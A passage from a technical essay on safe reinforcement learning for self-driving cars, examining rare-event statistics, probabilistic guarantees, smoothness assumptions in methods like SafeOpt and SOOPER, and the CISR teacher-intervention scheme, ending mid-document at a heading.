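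Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. Autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no deadlier. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the distance needed would rise to about 435 million miles.

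Waymo's 171 million driverless miles are enough to compare its injury crash rate with that of human drivers, because injury crashes are fairly common. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused only about two deaths over that distance, so a comparison of deaths is much less certain.

Kalra and Paddock's calculation also assumes that the car stays the same throughout the test. A car that is learning, such as Kendall and colleagues', changes after every episode, and one safe episode is almost no evidence about a rare event. Engineers can count the crashes after a training run, but they have hardly any data on the policy they are about to try. Test mileage therefore can't replace a proof that the car is safe while it learns.

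### Why the learner rarely sees what it has to avoid

Rare accidents are a problem for the learning algorithm as well as for the tester. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show this with a short lemma about the variance of the total reward R, which measures how widely R scatters around its average. Suppose again that an accident happens with probability p and scores −r, while every other trip scores between −1 and 1. By definition,

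Var[R] = E[R²] − (E[R])²

The accidents alone contribute p × r² to E[R²], and ordinary trips can only add to it. The average E[R] can't be further from zero than pr + (1 − p). Therefore

Var[R] ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

If p = 10⁻⁶ and the penalty is well above 1/p, for example r = 10⁷, the first term is 10⁸ and the second is about 121, so the variance is about 10⁸. The variance for ordinary trips alone is at most 1.

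The error in an average over n trips shrinks with √(Var/n). A learner needs ten billion trips to estimate the average reward to within about 0.1 when accidents are included, compared with at most 100 if accidents never happen.

In practice, the learner updates its policy after far fewer trips. If a batch contains 1,000 trips, about 999 batches in 1,000 will include no accident, and those updates train the car as if accidents were impossible. Following too closely will seem to work as long as nobody in front brakes hard. When an accident does occur, it lowers the batch's average reward by 10,000 points, and the update makes every decision in that trip less likely, including the sensible ones. A trip contains about 250 decisions in the merging manoeuvre that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues studied.

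Subtracting a baseline doesn't solve the problem, because the learner has to estimate the baseline from the same erratic scores. In a CMDP the cost is only 0 or 1, but estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10 per cent still takes about 100 million trips. In a Lagrangian method, λ replaces r and has to become just as large before it deters the learner.

The lemma does not apply if there are signs of danger other than the accident itself. Engineers can give the learner more frequent warnings by penalizing near misses as well as collisions. Tomashevskiy tested a mechanism that replaces risky actions while the car drives, and measured risk by the distance to other vehicles because collisions are rare in short simulations, while near misses are frequent enough to reveal changes in safety. But a limit on near misses controls collisions only to the extent that the two are correlated,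 and someone has to decide what counts as near. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prefer to keep safety out of the learning. In their approach, the car learns what to aim for, and fixed rules constrain how it gets there.

### The case for accepting a small probability

Defenders of probabilistic guarantees can answer that nothing on the road is certain. Brakes fail, tyres burst, and people drive without any proof that they are safe. A standard that ruled out every training method with any chance of harm would also rule out driving. So the size of δ is what matters, and making it very small is surprisingly easy.

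Most of these proofs put a margin of error around the learner's current estimates. The margin typically grows with √log(1/δ), a term that also appears in the bound on training time in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Making the chance of failure δ ten million times smaller, from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁹, raises this term only from about 2.1 to about 4.6, so that part of the margin roughly doubles. Margins usually narrow with the square root of the amount of data, so the learner would need about four and a half times as much data to bring that part back to its earlier width.

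This answer defeats the idea that any probability short of certainty disqualifies a method. But the probability that is cheap to reduce is often not the one that injures people. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, prove a guarantee for a car near a pedestrian that contains two probabilities:

P( P(the trip is safe) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ

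The method learns from recordings of how pedestrians move. δ is the chance that the recordings are misleading, and α is the risk on each trip when they are not. In the experiments, α is 0.1, δ is 0.05, and the car collects 1,000 recordings before each change of policy. The proof holds only if √(ln(1/δ) / 2N) is smaller than α, where N is the number of recordings. Reducing δ to 10⁻⁹ would take only about 40 recordings beyond the 1,000, but reducing α to 10⁻⁶ would take 1.5 trillion. A simpler version of the method, with no separate δ, would still need about a million recordings for that α.

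Each policy update also carries its own 5 per cent chance of misleading recordings. If these chances are independent, the probability of avoiding misleading recordings through 20 updates is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

Methods that can offer a tiny δ from modest data usually rely on an assumption about rare events. Wendl and colleagues assume that random disturbances follow a bell curve, and note that the proof would also work for other distributions in which large disturbances are similarly rare. Under that assumption, a learner can infer from many small disturbances how unlikely a huge one is. This is reasonable for gusts of wind or imprecise sensor readings. But small disturbances are poor evidence of how often a child runs out between parked cars, because that is a different kind of event.

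### When the assumptions are false

Every one of these proofs starts from assumptions, and δ does not include the chance that they are wrong. If A stands for all of a proof's assumptions together, then

P(violation) ≤ δ + P(A is false)

Suppose A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false. Reducing δ from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁹ lowers the total from 0.011 to about 0.001, and reducing δ further barely changes it. In many cases, nobody can quantify P(A is false).

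Besides the bell curve, Wendl and colleagues' theorem assumes that outcomes change smoothly and that the learner has a cautious policy to fall back on. It also assumes a known limit on the complexity of the car's dynamics, as measured by the RKHS norm. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) examined what happens when engineers get this kind of limit wrong.

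They studied SafeOpt, a widely used family of algorithms for tuning a machine without trying dangerous settings. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from samples and says how uncertain each prediction is. The algorithm tries a setting only if the lower end of its predicted range is safe:

μ(x) − β × σ(x) ≥ h

Here μ(x) is the prediction for setting x, σ(x) its uncertainty, and h the safety threshold. The theory specifies how large β must be for the range to contain the true function with probability 1 − δ. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, all earlier implementations instead set β to 2 or another convenient constant, which voids the guarantee. In their numerical experiments, such constants could produce ranges that missed the true function even in fairly easy cases. Using the correct formula restored safety, but only when the assumed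 limit on the RKHS norm was valid. With an invalid limit, the algorithm tried unsafe settings, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a valid limit from ordinary engineering knowledge.

In traffic, the weakest assumption is probably that other people will keep behaving as they did in the data. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with planners that use *conformal prediction*. This technique measures how far off a motion predictor was in past recordings, finds the distance that would have covered, say, 90 per cent of the errors, and draws a region of that size around each new prediction. The planner then keeps the car out of that region. The 90 per cent guarantee holds on a new trip only if other road users move as they did in the recordings.

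The simulated car shared a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. In ten test settings, these agents moved slightly faster than in the recordings and headed for places increasingly different from the recorded ones. A planner that relied on the old recordings and planned its whole route in advance often violated the safety condition. Replanning at every step reduced the collisions, even though the agents still strayed outside their predicted regions too often. So a guarantee can fail without causing a crash if the car has time to correct itself. Two other planners widened their regions to allow for the change and met the 90 per cent target in all ten settings, but they needed data from the new conditions or similar ones to do so.

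A car that is learning causes such changes itself, because people react to how it drives. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a pedestrian who moves away when the car comes close, and gave the planner a predictor that ignores this reaction. The target was again 90 per cent, here the share of trips on which the pedestrian stayed inside the predicted region. When the planner calibrated its regions without allowing for the reaction, that share fell to nearly zero. When it recalibrated after each episode but did not allow for the effect of its next change of policy, the share also fell to nearly zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the policy had settled. These figures measure how often the predictions held, not how often the car hit the pedestrian, but the safety proof depends on the predictions.

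Their own method met the target. It widens the region in advance by the largest change that a new plan for the car could cause in the pedestrian's path, which again assumes that people react smoothly. In a second experiment, with small drones, even the planners that ignored reactions had no collisions. The other drones had trained together and were already avoiding one another, so a change in one drone's policy hardly affected the rest. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) describes the same circular problem for cars and other agents, and also proposes recalibrating repeatedly as they adapt to each other.

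A wrong assumption doesn't always lead to harm. In the experiments with humanoid and flying robots in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some conditions of the safety theorems did not hold, including the required number of trial runs and the size of the learning steps, yet the robots were safer than the theorems required. Proofs of this kind have to allow for the worst case, so they often leave a wide safety margin, but a guarantee can't include a margin that nobody has calculated. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) reports a less reassuring result. Two safety mechanisms, calibrated in the same way and at the same nominal level, had violation rates of 2 and 22 per cent in 50 trials each. The paper attributes the difference partly to a mismatch between the conditions in training and in use.

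The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most public work on large neural networks that drive cars directly from sensor data offers better test results but no formal guarantee. For these systems, the choice between a high-probability guarantee and a stricter one therefore rarely arises.

High probability is thus a smaller obstacle than Turchetta and colleagues suggest, and unverified assumptions are a larger one. A guarantee with no failure probability δ still depends on assumptions. Their proof that a learner will never violate a constraint assumes that no action can lead directly to an unsafe state from a state where the teacher does not intervene. Public roads can break this assumption, because another driver can hit a car stopped at a red light.

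## Why smoothness assumptions fail in traffic

In premise 4, Matteo Turchetta and colleagues argue that existing methods of safe exploration depend on smoothness and that driving lacks it. Turchetta and his co-author Andreas Krause had earlier helped develop two of the algorithms described below, both of which assume smoothness.

### How one safe trial certifies the next

Suppose engineers want to know how fast a test car can take a bend on a closed track. At each speed they measure the clearance, the smallest distance between the tyres and the edge of the lane, and they want it to be at least 0.2 metres. At 30 km/h the clearance is 0.8 metres. On its own, this measurement gives no information about the clearance at 31 km/h, where the car might leave the road.

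A smoothness assumption links the two speeds. If the clearance f has a Lipschitz constant L, then for any two speeds x and x′

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

where d(x, x′) is the difference between the speeds. Suppose the engineers know that the clearance never changes by more than 0.05 metres per km/h. At 35 km/h it must then be at least 0.8 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.55 metres, so the car can safely try that speed.

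Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, built the original version of SafeOpt on this reasoning. It starts from at least one setting that engineers know to be safe. It then certifies a new setting x′ if, for some certified setting x,

ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

Here ℓ(x) is a lower bound on the outcome at x, and h is the safety threshold. In the bend, h is 0.2 metres, so the first trial certifies every speed up to 30 + (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.05 = 42 km/h. Suppose the measurements are exact and the clearance really falls by 0.025 metres per km/h, a rate the engineers don't know. If the car always tries the fastest certified speed, the trials go as follows.

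| Trial | Speed (km/h) | Clearance (m) | Fastest speed now certified (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.80 | 42 |
| 2 | 42 | 0.50 | 48 |
| 3 | 48 | 0.35 | 51 |
| 4 | 51 | 0.275 | 52.5 |
| 5 | 52.5 | 0.2375 | 53.25 |

The true limit is 54 km/h. Each trial halves the remaining distance to it, and the car never exceeds it.

Real measurements contain errors, so SafeOpt takes the lower bound ℓ(x) from a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process needs a *kernel*, a formula for how closely the outcomes at two settings are related. A common choice is

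k(x, x′) = s² × exp(−d(x, x′)² / 2w²)

where s is the typical size of the variation in outcomes, and w sets how far apart two settings can be before their outcomes have little to do with each other. Close to a setting that the car has tried, the prediction follows the measurement and the uncertainty is small. The uncertainty grows with distance.

The SafeOpt rule described earlier uses only the Gaussian process's prediction and needs no L. Sui and colleagues mention this option, and *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) developed it for tuning the controllers of four-rotor drones. In the bend, a model could have one exact measurement at 30 km/h, s = 0.4 metres and a default guess that the clearance is exactly at the threshold. With a margin of two standard deviations and w = 20 km/h, the rule then certifies speeds up to about 43 km/h. With w = 40 km/h,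 it certifies speeds up to about 57 km/h, which is above the true limit. The rule therefore still assumes smoothness, through w instead of L.

SafeOpt considers the certified settings that might be the best or might help certify others, and tries the one with the most uncertain outcome, even if it isn't the most extreme. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting it tries is safe and it eventually finds a nearly optimal one among those it can reach. The proof assumes a known L, a known bound on the RKHS norm of f, and bounded measurement errors that average zero. They tested the algorithm on artificial functions, film ratings, and data from electrical stimulation of the spinal cords of injured rats. In all of these tests, one trial has no effect on the next.

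SafeOpt can only reach new options by expanding outwards from those it has certified as safe, so it can't cross an unsafe gap. A car approaching a pedestrian who is crossing the road can safely pass well before she reaches its lane or wait until she has left it, but some timings in between would cause a collision. If the car started with only waiting certified as safe, SafeOpt would never certify going first.

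### Extending the rule to a moving vehicle

A driving policy makes many decisions in a row, and each one changes the situation for the next. An action that looks harmless can still leave the car in a state from which it can't recover. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines safety as the ability to return. A car that is exploring should always be able to get back to a state such as driving at a reasonable speed in the middle of its lane.

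To check this, they use a *Lyapunov function* v, which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, energy is often a good candidate. If v falls at every step from every state where v is below some value c, a vehicle that starts in one of those states stays among them and eventually reaches the target.

A computer can't check infinitely many states, so the method checks a grid with spacing τ and uses smoothness to cover the gaps between grid points. At each grid point x it requires

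u(x) < v(x) − L_Δv × τ, where L_Δv = L_v × L_f × (L_π + 1) + L_v

Here u(x) is an upper bound on v after the next step, and L_v, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the function v, the vehicle's dynamics and the policy. With L_v = 1, L_π = 3 and L_f = 2, the combined constant is 9. If the dynamics are ten times as abrupt (L_f = 20), the constant rises to 81, so the grid must be nine times as fine to keep the same margin. For a car with four state variables, such as position in the lane, heading, speed and rate of turn, the grid must then have 9⁴ = 6,561 times as many points.

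Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the dynamics and the policy are Lipschitz continuous, that the learned model's uncertainty estimates are reliable, and that some initial policy is safe in a small region. They make the first assumption because, in a discontinuous system, even a slight change of policy can lead to drastically different behaviour. Turchetta and colleagues later made the same point about driving. Berkenkamp's group tested the method on a simulated pendulum, which the controller had to balance upright with a motor too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The pendulum never fell during training. For this test they set the margin β to 2, because the value required by the theory was too conservative for efficient learning.

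*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that plans several steps ahead. Before the vehicle acts, the algorithm looks for a sequence of commands that would return the vehicle to a known safe region, where a simple backup controller can keep it safe. In the paper's driving example, this region is a small area around the centre of the lane. The vehicle carries out the first command, and the algorithm plans again. If the algorithm finds no valid plan, the vehicle completes the last valid one and then switches to the backup controller.

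The plan has to work for every future that the model considers possible. The algorithm therefore surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid that should contain the true state. At each step it enlarges the ellipsoid by an error allowance of

β × σ + L_g × r + ½ × L_∇h × r²

where σ is the model's uncertainty, r is the size of the current ellipsoid, and the two constants limit how sharply the unknown and known parts of the dynamics can vary. Since r appears in its own update, errors compound, and they compound faster when the constants are large. In an experiment with a simulated pendulum, planning four steps ahead let the algorithm explore more than planning one step ahead. At five steps, the final ellipsoid had become so large that few plans qualified, and exploration was too cautious.

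Koller and colleagues assume Lipschitz continuous dynamics, reliable uncertainty estimates and a working backup controller. Driving is their running example, but they tested the method only on a pendulum and a cart balancing a pole. Their constraints also describe a fixed region with straight edges, such as a motorway lane or a race track, and their model doesn't include other road users.

### Braking half a metre too late

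A car at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 13.9² / (2 × 8) = 12.1 metres to stop. Suppose a pedestrian is standing in its lane. If the car starts braking 12.1 metres away, it stops just in front of her. If it starts x metres later, it still has x metres of braking left when it reaches her, and its speed at that point is

v = √(2 × 8 × x) = 4√x metres per second

A Lipschitz constant for the impact speed would have to satisfy 4√x ≤ L × x, which means L ≥ 4/√x.

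| Braking starts too late by | Impact speed | L must be at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 1.4 km/h | 40 |
| 10 cm | 4.6 km/h | 12.6 |
| 50 cm | 10 km/h | 5.7 |
| 1.39 m (a delay of 0.1 s) | 17 km/h | 3.4 |
| 6.94 m (a delay of 0.5 s) | 38 km/h | 1.5 |

The Lipschitz constant L has to be larger the closer the car is to the threshold. At the threshold, the slope is infinite, so no such constant exists.

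Whether this confirms premise 4 depends on what the engineer measures. The energy of the impact is proportional to v² = 16x, which rises in a straight line and so has a Lipschitz constant. An even better measure is the gap between the bumper and the pedestrian once the car has stopped. This gap shrinks by one metre for every metre the car delays braking, so L = 1. A learner could start by braking 30 metres away and move closer in certified steps, as in the bend.

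Steering errors cause a sharper change. Over 30 metres, a heading error of 1 degree moves a car sideways by 30 × tan 1° = 0.52 metres. A car that would have passed a cyclist with 40 centimetres to spare can therefore hit the cyclist at full speed. As the heading error grows, the impact speed and energy jump from zero to their full values once the error is large enough to cause contact, but the sideways distance to the cyclist changes gradually, by about half a metre per degree.

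A small change in the controls can separate safe passage from collision even when the underlying function is smooth, so this sensitivity does not by itself show that smoothness assumptions fail. In the bend, clearance varies smoothly with speed, yet a small change in speed can move it from just above 0.2 metres to just below. SafeOpt's rule is designed to stop the learner before it crosses such a threshold. The rule works as long as some measurable quantity, such as clearance, changes gradually as the learner approaches the threshold. A stationary pedestrian in plain view meets this condition.

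### Changes without gradual warning

Tyre grip is a borderline case for smoothness assumptions. A car that takes a bend of radius r at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. On a bend with a 50-metre radius, the maximum speed is therefore 72 km/h if dry asphalt allows 8 m/s², and about 25 km/h if ice allows only 1 m/s². On a uniform surface, grip falls steeply but continuously as the tyre begins to slide, so a large enough L covers the change. At the edge of an icy patch, however, the available grip drops within centimetres, and trials on the dry part of the road don't show this drop.

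People who emerge from behind obstacles are a harder problem, because the car's data doesn't show that they are there. Suppose a car passes a parked van at 50 km/h and a child steps out 10 metres ahead. Even if the car brakes instantly, it needs about 12 metres to stop, so it hits the child at about 21 km/h. If nobody is behind the van, passing it at the same speed is harmless, yet the state looks the same to the car. The outcome is therefore not a function of the state the car observes, so there is no such function to assume is smooth. After a thousand uneventful passes, a Gaussian process would have very little uncertainty at this spot, because its uncertainty depends on how much data it has for similar inputs, and the inputs don't include the child.

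Other drivers often make yes-or-no decisions. Suppose an oncoming driver is waiting to turn across the test car's lane and will go only if he has at least 5 seconds. From 70 metres away, the test car arrives in 5.04 seconds at 50 km/h and in 4.94 seconds at 51 km/h, so a 1 km/h difference in its speed determines whether he turns or waits. If he turns, the gap between the two cars shrinks by an amount that depends on how he makes the turn. The minimum time also differs from driver to driver. In their safety proof for a car near a pedestrian, described earlier, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues rule out such abrupt changes by assuming that people react smoothly.

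The car's perception can also change abruptly. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software kept changing its label for Elaine Herzberg, so a slightly different radar or lidar reading could change its prediction from her being stationary to her moving along the next lane. Methods such as Berkenkamp and colleagues' require both the policy and the vehicle's dynamics to be Lipschitz continuous. A driving system that sorts objects into categories and plans differently for each one breaks that requirement, even if everything on the road moves smoothly.

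Premise 4 is therefore right about traffic, although a small change in the controls is the weakest example to support it. The distance to a visible, stationary object changes gradually, and a learner can measure it safely. But a hidden child or a hesitating driver can act in a way that completely changes the outcome, even if no earlier trial came close to danger.

### Too large or too small

Engineers could try to allow for abrupt changes by choosing a larger L. The next table shows the drawback of doing this for the bend. For each value of L, it gives the speed certified by the first trial and the number of further trials needed to bring the certified speed within 1 km/h of the true limit of 54 km/h.

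| L (m per km/h) | Certified after the first trial | Further trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90 km/h | The car leaves its lane |
| 0.05 | 42 km/h | 4 |
| 0.1 | 36 km/h | 11 |
| 1 | 30.6 km/h | 125 |
| 10 | 30.06 km/h | 1,269 |

With L = 0.01, below the true slope of 0.025, the rule certifies 90 km/h after one trial at 30 km/h, although the car would cross the edge of its lane at any speed above 62 km/h. Nothing in the first measurement shows that L is too low. With L = 10, the rule is valid but almost useless, because each trial covers only a four-hundredth of the remaining distance. A driving policy also needs many more trials than this single-setting example, because it has to choose steering, speed and timing together. If there is a true jump anywhere in the range, no finite L is valid across it.

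*Transductive Active Learning* (2024) notes that the worst-case Lipschitz constant implied by the usual assumptions is typically too large for the safe set to expand. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) warns that accurate constants can be hard to compute in real applications, and that errors affect both which settings count as safe and how the safe set grows. It suggests relying on the Gaussian process alone in such cases. Some popular versions of SafeOpt do this, according to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024). The engineer then has to choose the right kernel and still needs a valid bound on the RKHS norm, the difficulty that Fiedler and colleagues described.

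*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) holds that the Lipschitz constant of an unknown safety constraint is known in many cases. For fixed obstacles, it follows from geometry. If a vehicle moves one metre, its distance to the nearest wall changes by at most one metre, whatever the wall's shape or position, so the constant is 1. A robot can explore an unmapped building on that basis. The reasoning fails when obstacles can move or appear between measurements.

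Using different values of L in different places would help. Berkenkamp and colleagues used local constants for their Lyapunov function instead of one global value, and found that this greatly sped up exploration. A car could use a small L on an empty road and a large one near a school, but it would have to identify the kind of place it is in before trying anything there.

### Learning on a race track

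One defence of the smoothness assumption is that it is meant to describe the vehicle's own motion, not that of pedestrians, and a car's response to steering and braking is smooth most of the time. Racing is a good test of this defence because the car drives close to the limit of its tyres while the edges of the track stay fixed.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) applies a method of this kind to autonomous car racing and to drones flying through obstacles. The learner keeps all the models of the vehicle that are consistent with its data. A plan qualifies only if it keeps the vehicle within the limits under all of these models and ends in a known safe set. The learner then picks a qualifying plan that, under at least one of the models, would lead to a state it knows little about.

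The learner gains information whether or not the vehicle reaches the expected state. If it does, the learner collects data there. If it doesn't, the difference shows that the model was wrong. As the set of plausible models shrinks, more plans qualify as safe and the vehicle drives faster. Prajapat and colleagues prove that the learner becomes accurate enough in a finite time, that it stays safe throughout with high probability, and that nobody has to reset the vehicle between attempts. In their experiments, the policies quickly approached the best possible performance while staying safe.

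This is stronger evidence than a pendulum experiment, and it shows that smoothness is a workable assumption for a fast car. The proof assumes Lipschitz continuous dynamics and policies, a known bound on the RKHS norm, and bounded disturbances. It also assumes that the learner knows the constraints in advance, which in racing are the edges of the track. On a public road, the most important constraints are where other people will be in the next few seconds, which nobody knows. Like SafeOpt, the method also can't find a safe way of driving if the only way to reach it is through policies that might be unsafe.

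### Replacing smoothness over space with sensed features

Another response is to change what is assumed to be smooth. In *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations*, Wachi, Wei and Sui (2021) point out that SafeOpt and its successors were designed for a learner that can measure safety only at its present position. Such a learner has to assume that neighbouring positions are similar. They agree that this assumption fails in driving, where safety changes steeply with the presence of vehicles and pedestrians. Sui was also the first author of the SafeOpt paper.

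A car, however, has cameras and other sensors, and can observe a place before it gets there. Wachi and colleagues' algorithm, SPO-LF, describes each place s within sensor range by a list of numbers φ(s), its *features*. It assumes that safety depends on them through

g(s) = μ(θ · φ(s))

The score θ · φ(s) depends on unknown weights θ. The fixed function μ turns this score into a safety value between 0 and 1, and a higher score always gives a higher safety value. The learner estimates the weights from places it has visited, then applies them to places it has only seen.

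Suppose that μ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)), that a clear stretch of lane scores 4, and that a pedestrian in the lane lowers the score by 6. The safety values are then 0.98 for the clear stretch and 0.12 for the one with a pedestrian. These stretches can be just one metre apart, in which case the Lipschitz rule would need an L of at least 0.86 per metre. An L that large would block almost all progress on the rest of the road. SPO-LF avoids this problem because it compares places by what the car senses there.

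SPO-LF certifies a place only if it is probably safe, the car can reach it through other certified places, and the car can get back. Wachi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner satisfies the safety constraint at every step and ends with a nearly optimal policy. In simulated robot tasks from Safety Gym, SPO-LF performed about as well as several established methods and took no unsafe actions.

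The approach still needs smoothness, but in the function μ rather than over space. The width of its safety margin is proportional to

(steepest slope of μ / shallowest slope of μ) × √log(3/δ)

In the pedestrian example, the logistic function's steepest slope is 0.25, about 14 times its slope of 0.018 at a score of 4. If clear road scored 10 instead of 4, the ratio would be about 5,500. A sharp distinction between safe and dangerous places therefore widens the margin, and the learner needs far more data. This is the same dilemma as with L, but it is less severe with features because the learner learns the weights only once and can then apply them everywhere.

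The other assumptions are more restrictive for driving. The model has a finite number of places, movement between them is fully predictable, and the safety of a place doesn't change over time. These assumptions suit a parked car but not a cyclist. The method can only use features that the sensors provide, so it can't account for a child hidden behind a van. If the software mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, the method assigns the same score as it would to a clear road.

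### Falling back on a cautious policy

Wendl and colleagues, cited earlier for guaranteeing a cost limit in every episode, kept the smoothness assumption and added a fallback policy. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a policy that is safe but not very good. Engineers can train this policy in a simulator or from recordings, with extra penalties wherever the model is uncertain.

While the car drives, the algorithm tests each action that the learner proposes. It adds up three amounts:

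1. the cost that the car has incurred so far in the episode,
2. the expected cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy from that point on,
3. a penalty for the model's uncertainty along that path.

If the total is below the limit, the car takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy chooses instead. Suppose the limit is 5, the cost so far is 1, and the expected future cost is 2. On a familiar stretch the uncertainty penalty is 1.5, so the total is 4.5 and the learner's action goes ahead. On an unfamiliar stretch the penalty is 3, the total is 6, and the cautious policy takes over. (The full version also gives later costs slightly less weight.)

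The learner practises in its own model of the world, where it can crash without consequences. Each simulated episode ends as soon as the cautious fallback policy would take over, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have collected from that point. This encourages it to find ways of driving that collect more reward without triggering the fallback. It also receives a bonus for visiting states about which the model is uncertain. As the model improves, the uncertainty penalty shrinks, and the car needs the fallback less often.

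Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a fast remote-controlled car, controlled 60 times a second, that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. They trained the cautious policy in a simulator. Across five repetitions, the policy SOOPER learned earned roughly twice the reward of the cautious one, and the average cost stayed within its limit throughout learning. Results were similar when they instead trained the cautious policy on about ten minutes of recorded driving from the car. SOOPER also stayed within the limit in a simulated version that included the forces between tyres and ground, even though the cautious policy had been trained with a model that ignored them.

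SOOPER's proof requires known Lipschitz constants for both the cost and the car's motion, but the cost in the car experiment has no such constant because it jumps. It is zero just outside an obstacle's radius and equals the car's kinetic energy just inside, and it rises by 1 when the car leaves the permitted area. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the experiment, but the car still stayed within its limit. This suggests that a good fallback can compensate for some abrupt changes in cost, at least when the obstacles don't move and the car passes them repeatedly.

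The theorem also limits only the expected cost, so it would allow an occasional hard hit on a tyre. For future work, Wendl and colleagues name constraints that hold with high probability in particular states, and learning without resets between episodes.

The theorem's strongest assumption is that, from every state, the cautious fallback policy incurs no more cost than the best policy that respects the limit. A simulator can produce such a policy for a small arena with three tyres. But when a child steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, no policy can prevent the collision by braking, and the only protection is to have slowed down before reaching the van. SOOPER would slow down in advance only if its model predicted a cost for children the car can't yet see.

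## An automatic teacher that rescues the learner

SOOPER's fallback policy has to be able to drive, if only cautiously. In 2020, Turchetta and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't need such a policy, called Curriculum Induction for Safe Reinforcement learning (CISR). It gives the learner a set of mechanisms that pull it out of danger, and an automatic teacher that decides which of them to use at each stage of training. The method is modeled on a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle, which the parent can do without being able to ride. The parent first fits training wheels, later runs alongside ready to catch the child, and later still relies on elbow and knee guards.

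### What an intervention does

An *intervention* consists of a set of trigger states, Dᵢ, and a reset rule, Tᵢ. When the learner enters a trigger state, a *reset controller* overrides its actions and takes it to a safe state outside Dᵢ. Engineers supply the interventions before training starts, and the learner can't see where the trigger states are.

Each intervention changes the learner's CMDP. Outside the trigger states everything works as before, and inside them the learner's action has no effect:

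Pᵢ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if s ∉ Dᵢ, and Tᵢ(s′ | s) if s ∈ Dᵢ

A rescue earns no reward and costs none. A learner could exploit this by driving at every obstacle and waiting for help, and its policy would be dangerous as soon as the teacher was gone. CISR therefore limits the help as well as the harm:

maximise E[ Σₜ rᵢ ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ 1(sₜ ∈ D) ] ≤ κᵢ  and  E[ Σₜ 1(sₜ ∈ Dᵢ) ] ≤ τᵢ

D is the set of unsafe states, and 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. So κᵢ limits the crashes that the reset controller fails to prevent, and τᵢ limits the number of rescues per episode. The learner trains with a Lagrangian method, which tends to exceed its limits before it meets them. If the reset controller works, this leads to extra rescues instead of crashes.

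### Two safety proofs

The first proposition, *eventual safety*, concerns the finished policy:

if τᵢ + κᵢ ≤ κ, then Π(Mᵢ) ⊆ Π(M)

Π(M) is the set of policies that meet the original limit κ, and Π(Mᵢ) is the set of policies that meet both limits while the teacher is present. Any policy that meets the limits with the teacher also meets the original limit without it, because runs with and without rescues are identical until the learner first enters a trigger state. Without rescues, crashes that follow a trigger state have probability at most τᵢ, since the chance of entering one is at most τᵢ. The remaining crashes involve no trigger state, so they would also have happened with the teacher, and their probability is at most κᵢ.

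In this proof, every rescue counts as a crash that would otherwise have happened. A limit of one crash in a million trips therefore allows at most one rescue in a million trips. By the rule of three, confirming that the learner meets this limit takes about three million trips without a rescue.

*Learning safety* covers the training itself. It requires that

D ⊆ Dᵢ, and P(s′ | s, a) = 0 for every s′ ∈ D, every s ∉ Dᵢ and every action a

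If every unsafe state is a trigger state, and no state outside the trigger states can lead to an unsafe state in a single step, the learner never enters an unsafe state during training, even if it acts at random. The proposition contains no δ and doesn't assume smoothness, so it avoids both features that Turchetta and colleagues criticise in other methods.

In a small grid example, the learner starts at A1 and moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. It has to reach D5 without falling into the lake at B3.

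| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | start | | rescue | | |
| **B** | | rescue | lake | rescue | |
| **C** | | | rescue | | |
| **D** | | | | | goal |

The trigger states are the lake, B3, and its four neighbours, A3, B2, B4 and C3. The learner can reach the lake only through these neighbours, and entering one sends it straight back to the cell it came from, so it can't fall in. It can still reach the goal along row D.

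If the engineers leave even one cell, such as B4, out of the trigger states, the proof no longer holds. The learner can walk along row A, going around A3 through the lower rows if necessary, then step into B4 and turn left into the lake. A learner that moves faster also has to be rescued farther from the danger. If it can jump two cells in a straight line, for example, it can go directly from B1 to B3, so the engineers have to add B1, B5 and D3 to the trigger states.

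### How the teacher chooses the order

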